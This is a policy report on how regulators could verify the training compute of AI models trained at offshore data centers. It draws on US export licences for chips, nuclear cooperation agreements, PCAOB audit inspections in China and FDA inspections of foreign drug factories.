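| Training run | Licence | What BIS probably learns | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer renting from a Malaysian operator in Johor | Required, because of both the country and the customer | Chips, site, operator and customer | Length of the run, utilisation, model |
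| American developer in an American company's data center in Johor | Exempt, with monthly reports | Chips delivered to the company | The tenant, and everything about the run |
| American developer renting from Humain in Riyadh | Required, because of the country | Chips, site and operator | The tenant, unless a condition covers it, and the run |
| French developer in a French company's data center in Norway | Normally none | Very little | Nearly everything |

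BIS has the best information about the first case, since the rule is about Chinese access to chips. If the Chinese developer later sold its model in Europe and declared that it had trained on 3,200 chips, the licence file would show that it had access to 16,000. But BIS couldn't tell what the other 12,800 chips were doing unless it had asked for the logs.

BIS could fill this gap by requiring the operator, as a condition of the licence, to keep scheduler logs for five years, report each large customer's chip-hours every month and let an independent auditor compare the logs with the reports. In the example, the first monthly report would show about 11.5 million chip-hours for the developer, more than the 6.9 million it later declares for the whole run.

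Such conditions would be easiest to defend for Chinese customers, because BIS issues licences to protect national security and foreign policy interests. An American developer in Riyadh could object that BIS was using an export licence to revive the reporting rule that the government dropped in 2025. The conditions are also a rather fragile basis for verification, because they are confidential, they can differ between buyers, and a new administration can stop including them.

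The rule could also reduce the information BIS gets. If Chinese developers stop renting chips in Malaysia and train at home on Chinese chips, the licensing system will no longer cover their training.

### Whether the EU could use the information

The AI Office has no right to see American licence files. The confidentiality rule that keeps the Gulf licences from the public also makes it hard for BIS to share licensing information with the AI Office, though the Commerce Secretary can release information when doing so is in the national interest. There seems to be no public arrangement for sharing chip records with the Office.

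In the Johor example, the AI Office can enforce a rule on training compute but can't see BIS's evidence that the developer's declaration is false. BIS has no such rule to enforce. If BIS told the AI Office only how many chips the developer has at its disposal, that would be enough for the AI Office to open an inquiry.

The AI Office could also ask the developer for a copy of the licence and any reports. A record of how many chips the developer had seems to fall under Article 91. But the developer may not have a copy, because the licence belongs to the exporter or the operator. The AI Office could ask the developer to get one from the operator, but an operator that has promised its supplier confidentiality might refuse.

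Even with full access to American licensing records, the AI Office would find little about the other three cases in the table, and nothing useful about a French developer's training run in Norway.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, the government has told operators to follow the American rules. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the rules would give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

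Malaysia has also asked American officials to explain the licensing process and how the rule treats services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It plans to pass the answer on to all 117 approved data center projects. Johari said that, as of 18 November, Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally traded or reexported chips, and that he wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

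After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, the ministry responded within days. It had Malaysia's investment agency tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Mustaffa.

Malaysia already requires a permit for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), an announcement by the trade ministry (MITI), tells companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. These rules give Malaysia a record of chips that leave legally, but not of how chips are used while they are in the country.

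A law the government is considering might do that. Days before the American rule appeared, Johari said the law would let the government monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). It could be more useful for verifying compute than the American rule, because Malaysia can send inspectors into a building in Johor and demand the operator's logs. A foreign verifier would still depend on Malaysia to share what it found, and the government's stated interest is in chips, not in the size of training runs.

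### Operators, lenders and lawyers

The head of a property consultancy in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but hadn't left, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That estimate comes from one anonymous source, and other people in the industry expect data centers with existing clients and a wider range of services to do better.

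Banks have started asking some of the same questions as BIS. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that lenders want proof of an export licence before they release money for chips, and that they are inspecting customer lists. The article, which doesn't give its sources, describes delays to a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres that would partly fund Malaysian sites whose clients include ByteDance. It also says a private credit fund backed away from a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud, which wanted to buy chips for a Thai data center expected to serve Tencent.

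A lender can refuse to lend until it sees the customer list, which gives it more immediate leverage than most regulators have. The list would be useful to a verifier because the operator prepared it for a bank before anyone asked about a particular training run. If the bank is in New York or London, the authorities there might be able to demand a copy. But lenders care about whether an operator can get chips and collect rent, so they have little reason to ask how long a tenant trained or how heavily it used the chips.

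The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of earlier data center projects with Chinese customers "contestable". The projects' operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which cloud companies had relied on for years. This dispute could make the operators less forthcoming, because they may have to describe services that BIS now suggests were illegal when they apply for a licence.

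The 90-day deadline may also be open to challenge. BIS controls exports, reexports and transfers, and an operator that keeps serving an existing tenant with chips it already owns could argue that it is doing none of these. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, many people see a gap in BIS's authority over remote access, which the bill the House passed in January 2026 aims to close. If a court found such a gap, BIS could still put conditions on new chips but would have a weaker claim to information about old ones.

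Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The purpose is to stay under the threshold or limit what needs a licence, but separation could also make verification easier. When a cluster serves one group of tenants and has its own logs and electricity meter, it is harder for a developer to claim that somebody else used the extra chips.

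### Can BIS check the chips?

BIS uses end-use checks to verify what buyers tell it. An officer may visit before BIS grants a licence to confirm that the buyer and the site are genuine, or after delivery to confirm that the goods are there. For chips, the officer can compare serial numbers in the racks with the supplier's delivery list. A careful check would establish how many chips were there on the day of the visit, but not how long a training run lasted. The operator could also move chips in before the visit and out again afterwards.

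The officer also needs the host state's cooperation. Under a policy introduced in 2022, if a government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Like the proposal by Baker and colleagues to penalise refusal itself, this policy may make a company suffer for its government's decision.

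BIS has few people for this work. In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered most of Southeast Asia. They completed more than a thousand checks a year with help from other American officials, but these covered all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects, and a large site can hold tens of thousands of chips.

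An officer could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of all of them. If an operator had moved 12,800 of its 16,000 chips elsewhere, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include a missing chip. Smaller losses are much harder to detect this way. If 1% of the chips were missing, the officer would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. Remote location checks could reduce the number of visits if the chips support them.

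Checking what tenants do with chips would require different skills from checking serial numbers. An officer who can match serial numbers may not be able to tell from network data whether a tenant used 12,800 chips to train a model or to recommend videos. The recommender exemption already requires somebody to make that distinction, and BIS would need either its own specialists or outside auditors to make it at more than a few sites.

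## Supplier rights in nuclear cooperation agreements as a model

An export licence binds the company that buys the chips, but not the government of the country where they end up. The United States supplies nuclear reactors and fuel only to countries whose governments first accept lasting American rights over what it supplies, and some AI policy researchers have suggested a similar bargain for AI chips. Most of these rights would let a verifier find out where chips are, and only a few would help establish how much computing a training run used. American agencies have made little use of the nuclear rights they have.

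### What section 123 requires

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a framework agreement, known as a "123 agreement", before the United States exports reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists more than 20 such agreements, including ones with the UAE, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia but none with Malaysia. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review a new agreement, and a standard one can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it.

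The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lists nine requirements, and six of them have a plausible equivalent for chips:

- Safeguards (inspection and accounting) continue for as long as the partner has the material or equipment, even if the agreement ends.
- A partner without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use another supplier's material.
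- The partner needs American consent before it passes the material on to another country or an unauthorised person.
- It needs consent before it enriches the material or reprocesses used fuel, because both processes can produce material for a bomb.
- It must protect the material against theft.
- The United States can demand the material and equipment back if a partner without nuclear weapons detonates a nuclear device or ends its international safeguards agreement.

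Most agreements add a right that isn't on the statute's list. If international inspection lapses, "fallback safeguards" let the supplier arrange a replacement.

### Tracking obligated material

Nuclear material from the United States is "obligated", meaning the terms of the cooperation agreement stay attached to it. Any plutonium that a partner makes with American fuel or in an American reactor is also obligated. Fuel from several suppliers is often mixed, and the uranium atoms can't be told apart by supplier, so governments track obligations in their accounts. Under the agreement with the UAE, for example, if American uranium makes up a third of the fuel in a reactor that another country supplied, American consent rights apply to a third of the plutonium the reactor produces.

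The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna, does most of the checking. Its inspectors compare a facility's books with what they can count and measure on site:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If the inspectors find 104 kg, its operator has to explain the missing 6 kg. Small differences are normal because measurements are never exact.

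However, the IAEA doesn't record which supplier's terms apply to the material, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IAEA also keeps its findings confidential unless the parties agree to let it share them. To find out how much American material a partner holds, the United States has to compare its records with the partner's.

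Nearly all the agreements oblige partners to report their inventories on request. The United States reconciled its accounts every year with only five partners, and exchanged figures for each facility with only one of them. Japan's annual report was 69 pages long, while the report from Euratom, the European nuclear community, which then had 27 member states, was one page. Australia, which exported about 13% of the world's uranium, reconciled its accounts with every partner each year and reported to its parliament on where the material was.

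### The UAE's enrichment pledge

The US–UAE agreement of 2009 goes further than the statute requires. Article 7 bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on its territory (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2009). President Obama told Congress that no American partner had accepted such a ban before and presented the agreement as a possible model for the region. Stein (2009) reports that some people still worried about the UAE's lax export controls and its relationship with Iran.

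The agreement also sets out in unusual detail what happens if the IAEA stops applying safeguards. The United States can then review the design of facilities, require records and send its own inspectors. They can install devices, take independent measurements and go anywhere necessary to account for the material. The UAE can reject a proposed inspector, but not unreasonably. A third government can share these rights if both parties agree and it has its own nuclear agreement with the United States.

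The right of return is also broader than the one in the statute. The United States can use it if the UAE seriously breaches the agreement's main terms, including the enrichment ban. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back and, if the breach wasn't deliberate, should try to give the UAE time to correct it.

The enrichment ban is now under pressure because, in another clause, the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. In July 2026 it agreed a nuclear deal that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium (The Straits Times, *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal*, 2026). The deal should take effect later in December, although the next Congress could make it difficult to implement, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The UAE can then ask to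 see the Saudi terms and to discuss changing its own. The same could happen with chips if Washington asked G42 for detailed usage records but asked Humain only for a yearly summary.

### India's disputes over consent and tracking

A supplier can have a legal right and still struggle to use it, as happened with India. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Congress tightened its nuclear export law in 1978, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station because India wouldn't accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. France took over the supply, followed by China and Russia. The United States and India meanwhile argued for years over whether India needed American permission to reprocess Tarapur's used fuel.

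When the United States and India resumed nuclear cooperation in 2008, the United States consented in advance to reprocessing. Kerr and Nikitin explain that India may reprocess American-obligated material only after building a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement covered two such facilities and set out how American officials could inspect their physical protection. India wanted permission to reprocess, and the United States got a right to visit the facilities, which its agreements normally don't include.

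The United States then wanted India to account separately for American-obligated material, while India maintained that IAEA inspection was enough. The two governments announced an understanding in January 2015. Press accounts at the time reported that the United States had dropped its demand for separate tracking, but the governments didn't publish the terms. A Gulf state that plans to buy tens of thousands of chips a year might bargain just as hard.

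### What the auditors found

In 1992 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report the location of all highly enriched uranium exported from the United States. The agencies estimated that 17,500 kg remained abroad, but in the 90 days they had, they could verify the location of only 1,160 kg, or about 7%. American and foreign figures agreed in 22 cases and disagreed in six, and in eight cases the partner didn't reply in time. The commission promised in its report to do further work on the mismatches, but almost two decades later GAO found no sign that anyone had completed it.

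The other 93% was not necessarily missing. Officials believed that more than 10,000 kg was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, under adequate protection, but they could have asked for figures instead of relying on belief. The official database accurately recorded what had left the United States, but its operators warned against using it to estimate how much was still in each place. A chip seller's delivery list would also record what was shipped without showing where it is now.

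None of the 27 agreements then in force gave the United States a specific right to check how well a partner guarded the material. U.S. teams visited sites when partners let them in. On 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, sites met international security guidelines 27 times and fell short 21 times. The results of the other seven visits are unknown. The United States had never used its right of return or its fallback safeguards.

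The agencies rejected most of GAO's recommendations and called yearly reconciliation with every partner unnecessary. Their argument was reasonable, since the IAEA was already inspecting the material and partners have their own reasons to guard it. They also worried about reciprocity, because the United States would have had to report on hundreds of facilities that held Australian material, while Australia would have had to report on only a few. This objection would matter less for chips, which mostly travel in one direction.

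A follow-up audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), found that the Department of Energy had beaten its target for removing or disposing of vulnerable material by more than 400 kg. But the agencies still had no inventory of American plutonium abroad, and they hadn't visited 11 important sites in over 20 years. Those sites together held more than 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium.

American teams were more successful at arranging visits when the partner country wanted something from the United States. In two cases after 2000, a team was allowed to visit when the country applied for more highly enriched uranium. Chip buyers order new hardware far more often than research reactors need fuel, so a chip supplier would have this leverage more regularly.

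### The same rights applied to chips

The table applies each right to a foreign data center with American chips. The third column uses the terms of the formula for training compute: the number of chips (N), the length of the run (L), the chip's peak speed (H) and utilisation (U).

| Nuclear right | Version for chips | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory reports | The operator regularly lists its chips by serial number and site | N for the whole site, and H |
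| Consent before retransfer | The operator needs consent before it resells chips or takes on a large new tenant | N for each tenant, and an upper limit on L |
| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | The operator needs consent before it hosts a training run above a set size | N, L and U as the developer plans or declares them |
| Physical protection | The operator meets security standards and accepts visits | N on the day of the visit |
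| Return | The supplier takes the chips back or disables them | Nothing about past runs |
| Fallback safeguards | An inspector can read logs and meters and take measurements | N, L and U |

Take the running example, in which a developer trains on 16,000 H100s for 90 days and declares 3,200 chips and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A yearly inventory would confirm that the site has 16,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform this much computation in a year:

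16,000 × 31,536,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 20 times what the developer declared, but the operator may have other customers, so the inventory doesn't contradict the declaration.

If the operator also needed consent to rent to large tenants, the file would show that this developer had all 16,000 chips for 90 days. That record would be about as useful as a cloud company's bill. It would show that the developer had far more chips than it declared, but only an inspector with access to the scheduler logs and usage records could tell what the other 12,800 were used for.

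Inventories, security visits and the right of return mainly concern where chips are. Consent to new tenants links chips to a developer and puts an upper limit on how much compute that developer could have used on them. Access to logs is the only one of these rights that could establish the training compute. The United States holds the equivalent right in reserve in nuclear agreements and has never used it, but a chip agreement would have to make such access routine.

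Requiring consent before a large run would give the host early notice, much as the EU's notification duty does for the AI Office. It would also depend on the developer's honesty, because a developer that plans to falsely declare 3,200 chips would ask for permission to use 3,200, or not ask at all.

A promise from the host government would help with all of these rights. An operator in Riyadh that handed over its logs under an agreement its own government had signed would face much less legal risk from blocking laws and secrecy offences than one that did so only to meet American licence conditions.

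### Chips for peace

The best-known proposal along these lines is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. Member countries would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and working together to keep non-members from undercutting the rules. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips.

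This arrangement is a club of states, while a 123 agreement is usually between two governments. An international body would set standards, each member would enforce them on its own territory, and experts from the body or from other members would assess that enforcement. For an offshore training run, the host state's regulator would inspect the data center, rather than the foreign experts.

That gives the work to the one government that can enter the data center without permission, but it also relies on that government to be strict with its own companies. O'Keefe acknowledges that states may be tempted to be lenient with their national champions, which is a particular worry with companies as close to their governments as G42 and Humain.

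Tim Fist, who co-wrote an Institute for Progress report on power for AI data centers, described a more gradual route. He told Transformer that supplying chips conditionally through the validated end user program, which BIS had just opened to data centers, could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style" system with many member countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how a buyer uses its chips, they would have less need to ban sales to whole countries, and American chip companies could sell more.

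None of these proposals sets out a reporting duty for training compute in detail. O'Keefe expects that monitoring the largest cloud customers would be enough to identify the developers of advanced models. Identifying them would let a regulator ask about their training compute, but not verify their answers.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas that inspectors have to weigh and sample. Few companies are involved in making advanced chips. O'Keefe puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced AI chip production at 90%, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. A supplier could therefore start with a nearly complete list of what it had sold. The missing uranium figures suggest that somebody also has to keep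 the list up to date.

Computation is much harder to account for than either. A verifier could draw up a balance in chip-hours instead of kilograms. In the example, the developer would have to explain 27.6 million chip-hours. An inspector who doubts a uranium balance can usually measure the uranium again. But a chip that spent last winter training a model looks the same as one that sat idle, so a chip-hour balance is only as reliable as the records the operator made at the time.

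Trained models don't fit the system either, because they can be copied. The United States keeps rights over plutonium that a partner makes with American fuel, and a similar clause could cover models that a developer trains on American chips. But a country that secretly moves a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less in its store, whereas a developer can copy its model to another country and keep the original. Copying is a serious problem for an agreement meant to stop models from spreading. It matters less for verifying training compute, because copying a model afterwards doesn't change how much compute the data center used to train it.

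An outright ban on large training runs would also be harder to police than the UAE's ban on enrichment. An enrichment plant is a specialised facility, and the UAE isn't allowed to have one. If the UAE promised never to host a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could still own all the chips it needed to break the promise and say they were for serving users.

AI chips age much faster than nuclear material. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and the UAE agreement runs for 30 years, with controls that outlast it, but a leading AI chip is outdated after perhaps five. The threat to take chips back weakens as they lose value, and under terms like the UAE's the supplier would have to pay for them. At an assumed $25,000 each, 16,000 new H100s would cost $400 million. Disabling them remotely might be cheaper, but O'Keefe treats hardware that blocks risky uses as speculative. The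 short life of chips does help the supplier in one way, because an operator that wants to stay competitive needs a new licence every few years. The duty to keep logs should continue after the operator scraps the hardware.

Fallback safeguards assume that the IAEA normally carries out inspections. AI chips have no equivalent body, so the United States would be the only inspector and would have to provide the staff. BIS already has few people for its end-use checks. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that nobody yet knows whether checks on AI can work at an acceptable cost. Baker and colleagues conclude that many of the technical methods for verifying what chips do have yet to be built or properly tested.

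A European verifier would need to see the inspection results, whoever did the inspecting. The fallback clause in the UAE agreement lets a third government inspect alongside the United States and share the information, and a chip agreement could give the EU that role. The United States might refuse to share the role, and American developers would probably object.

**Other suppliers.** India found new fuel suppliers when the United States stopped deliveries, and a host that disliked American terms might look for other chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that China's investments could eventually create an alternative supply beyond American control, and that traditional partners' worries about relying on American technology might increase demand for it. Even if Chinese chips were worse than Nvidia's, a host could use them as leverage if they were good enough to make its threat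 to switch believable.

A host country could also buy chips from both the United States and China. If American rights covered only American chips, a developer could run part of its training on a nearby cluster of Chinese chips and leave that part out of its declaration. Nuclear agreements prevent this by requiring inspection of all the host's nuclear material, whoever supplied it. A similar rule for chips would require the host to account for every large cluster on its territory, and someone would have to look for undeclared ones. Nuclear buyers accept such broad inspection partly because the main suppliers agreed in 1992 to require it. China is the most likely alternative supplier of AI chips, and it has little reason to insist on terms that would help American or European verifiers.

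## Inspection abroad in auditing and medicines

The United States has never used its fallback right to inspect nuclear material in other countries, but two American regulators send inspectors abroad every year. One inspects the accountants of foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges, and the other inspects foreign factories that make drugs for American patients. Neither can enter a building abroad by force, but the inspections work because the United States can shut a company out of its market if inspectors can't get in.

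### Thirteen years of refusal

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors, including those based abroad. Its inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's audits and read the working papers, in which the auditor recorded what it examined and concluded. They don't recheck the company's books.

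More than 50 jurisdictions had accepted such inspections by 2022, but mainland China and Hong Kong had not. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces the dispute to 2009 Chinese rules that limited foreign access to audit documents on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found the access inadequate and the talks stalled.

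In April 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting auditors there. If so, companies that use those auditors must make extra disclosures, and after three consecutive years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans trading in their shares.

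In 2021 the PCAOB made that finding about mainland China and Hong Kong. It affected 15 accounting firms, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The ban would have started in 2024, and Congress was considering a bill to bring it forward to 2023. On 26 August 2022, China signed an agreement.

The Congressional Research Service thinks the act probably prompted China to sign. The timing supports this, since a memorandum and a pilot without a deadline had achieved very little.

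### The 2022 agreement and its first test

In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*, Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, listed four Chinese commitments. The PCAOB could choose any audit, interview anyone who had worked on it, see complete working papers and pass information to the SEC. Inspectors could see some sensitive details, such as personal information, unredacted but under "view only" procedures.

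China described the agreement differently. Its officials spoke of "mutual" oversight and said Chinese authorities would obtain the documents, hand them over and take part in interviews. They also expected the Americans to work from Hong Kong. The governments didn't publish the text, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders couldn't tell which description was more accurate.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting that it had access. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They inspected eight engagements at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately included types of audit that China had kept closed, such as those of large state-owned companies. The inspectors also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether China would meet both deadlines. It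 did, and in December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding.

Two weeks before the agreement, five large, sensitive state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from the New York Stock Exchange.

### What the inspectors found

In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen engagements it inspected and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but doesn't show that the company's accounts were false.

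Seven out of eight is a very high rate, but the sample was small and the inspectors chose it partly for risk. The PCAOB also said such results were normal for a first inspection. PCAOB staff reported a rate of 46% across all the firms it inspected in 2023 and 34% at the six largest American networks. The overall rate fell to 39% in 2024, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms* (2025).

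Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four auditors a total of $7.9 million. Its previous record for a China-based firm was $50,000. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* reports that $7 million of the total came from two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests. More than 1,000 people at PwC Hong Kong took part. The PCAOB learned of the sharing through its 2022 inspections.

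The third case is closer to a false compute figure. The audit firm Shandong Haoxin promised Gridsum, a software company, a clean opinion before Gridsum had hired it. It delivered that opinion one day after its appointment, relying mostly on the previous auditor's draft papers. That was in early 2019, so the PCAOB built its case more than four years later from documents and testimony.

### The position in 2026

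Inspections have continued. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the second round would again be run from Hong Kong and cover about a dozen companies. By the end of 2023 the PCAOB had inspected firms that audited 99% of the relevant companies by market value. In November 2024 it sanctioned a mainland firm for missing filings and failing to cooperate with an investigation, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Sanctions Chinese Public Accounting Firm for Violations of PCAOB Reporting*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm that had worked on Luckin's audits.

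American officials still have doubts about China's compliance. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports that the SEC's chair told new PCAOB board members to look into suspicions that China was "gaming" the agreement. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair spent four days in mainland China and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). This was the first mainland visit by a PCAOB chair since the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement at the time.

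The threat of delisting remains. Congress cut the waiting period from three years to two in December 2022, and the board must consider at least once a year whether to make a new finding, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. The board doesn't seem to have made one since 2022.

### Foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had less trouble getting into foreign factories. Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The FDA can then stop the drug at the border. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a compute rule should penalise refusal itself.

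Inspectors can also have trouble identifying the right factory. In 2008 doctors linked dozens of American deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from China. The FDA had never inspected the plant that made the active ingredient, partly because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. The FDA opened offices in China and India soon afterwards. A compute verifier that has only a Singapore billing address could likewise misidentify the data center it needs to inspect.

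The FDA said in 2025 that it carries out about 3,000 foreign and 12,000 domestic inspections a year, covering food and other products as well as drugs. GAO, the congressional audit office, has criticised the foreign drug inspections for years, often over staffing. In fiscal year 2023 the FDA made 36% fewer drug inspections, at home and abroad, than in 2019. By mid-2024, about 16% of its drug investigator posts were vacant.

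Foreign inspections also depend on travel. GAO found that the FDA made only three foreign drug inspections between March and October 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. The FDA relied more on requests for records and other regulators' reports, but it doesn't consider a review of records equivalent to an inspection. The EU's AI Office starts in roughly the same position for offshore training runs, with documents but no site visits.

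Exclusion also becomes a weaker threat when the importing country needs the product. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found bags of shredded quality records at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India. The plant made about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug, and its shutdown contributed to a severe shortage. When the FDA later restricted imports from Intas, it exempted some drugs in short supply. The European Commission might similarly hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use.

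### Twelve weeks' notice

FDA inspections in the United States are usually unannounced. GAO reported in 2019 that factories abroad often had up to 12 weeks' notice when the inspectors came from the United States, which gave the factories time to fix or hide problems. The inspectors also sometimes relied on translators the factory provided.

The effect of advance notice is hard to measure, because regulators may choose surprise visits for the factories they already suspect. The best evidence may be the FDA's 2014–2015 pilot of inspections in India with little or no warning. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. The FDA said in 2025 that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with advance notice, and that it would make more unannounced foreign visits.

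The training run in the example lasts 90 days. If the operator received twelve weeks' notice (84 days) on the first day, the inspectors would arrive with six days of training left. With slightly more notice, they would arrive after the run had ended and find the cluster being used for other work.

### The EU–US mutual recognition agreement

American and European drug inspectors used to visit many of the same factories. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side now normally relies on the inspections the other carries out in its own territory. An FDA official can read a French inspector's report on a plant in Lyon instead of flying there. Each side can still send its own team if it has a reason to, and may also use the other's reports on plants in third countries.

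The United States and the EU signed the original agreement in 1998 but never fully applied its section on medicines, which they replaced in 2017. The FDA assessed each member state's laws, inspector training and inspection practices separately. It recognised the first eight member states in November 2017 and the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed.

A similar agreement on compute would avoid sending foreign officials into sensitive buildings. If the EU and the United States each inspected the clusters on their own territory, they could exchange one confirmed compute total for each large run. But mutual recognition only works when both sides already have competent inspectors and similar rules. No American law now requires an inspector to check training compute, so the EU would have no American inspections to recognise.

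### Conditions for inspection by consent

Five conditions seem to explain most of the success of foreign inspections in auditing and medicines. The AI Office currently meets the first quite well and the other four poorly.

| Condition | Audit files in China | Foreign drug factories | AI Office at a Gulf or Malaysian site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market worth keeping | US stock exchanges | US drug sales | EU sales, for developers that have them |
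| A credible threat of exclusion | Trading ban after a fixed number of years | Import ban after refusal | Withdrawal is possible, with no fixed date |
| Host-state consent | 2022 agreement | Usually informal, though inspectors need visas | None |
| Agreed handling of secrets | "View only" procedures | Confidentiality rules and agreements | None for sites abroad |
| Enough inspectors | Over 30 for the first round | Persistent vacancies | A small unit with many other duties |

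The EU's leverage is also less direct than the table suggests. China had to consent to the audit inspections, and Chinese companies would have suffered from the delistings. If an American developer trains a model in Riyadh, a European ban would hurt the developer, but inspectors would need Saudi Arabia's consent. The ban would put pressure on the Saudi government only if developers started choosing other countries to avoid it. The United States has more direct leverage over Gulf governments because they want its chips.

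A European law modelled on the American act could increase the pressure. The AI Office would decide each year whether it could inspect large training runs in a given country. After two years of obstruction, the EU would bar new models trained there. The rule would apply to the whole country, so the AI Office wouldn't have to prove that a particular developer had lied. It would also hurt honest developers, as the American act would have hurt many of the 191 companies, but that would give them a reason to lobby the host government or move their next run elsewhere. The AI Office would still depend on developers to report truthfully where they trained.

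An American inspector would get access more easily because the US Bureau of Industry and Security already makes end-use checks in both regions, but would have no declared compute figure to verify.

### What an inspector would need to see

The PCAOB's tests for complete access translate quite well to the running example, in which a developer uses 16,000 chips and declares 3,200.

The PCAOB insists on choosing which audits it inspects. A compute inspector would likewise have to choose which racks and days to examine, because a developer given that choice could show the 3,200 declared chips and leave out the rest.

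Inspectors must also be able to see complete records and keep what they need. The operator might want to hide its other tenants' jobs, but the developer could have disguised its work on the missing 12,800 chips as another tenant's. A "view only" procedure would address both concerns fairly well. The inspector could read the full scheduler log in Johor, take notes on who used each group of chips, and leave with only the developer's total chip-hours and average utilisation. The developer's code and model weights could stay closed unless the totals didn't add up.

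The inspector would also need to interview the engineers who ran the cluster, preferably without their managers.

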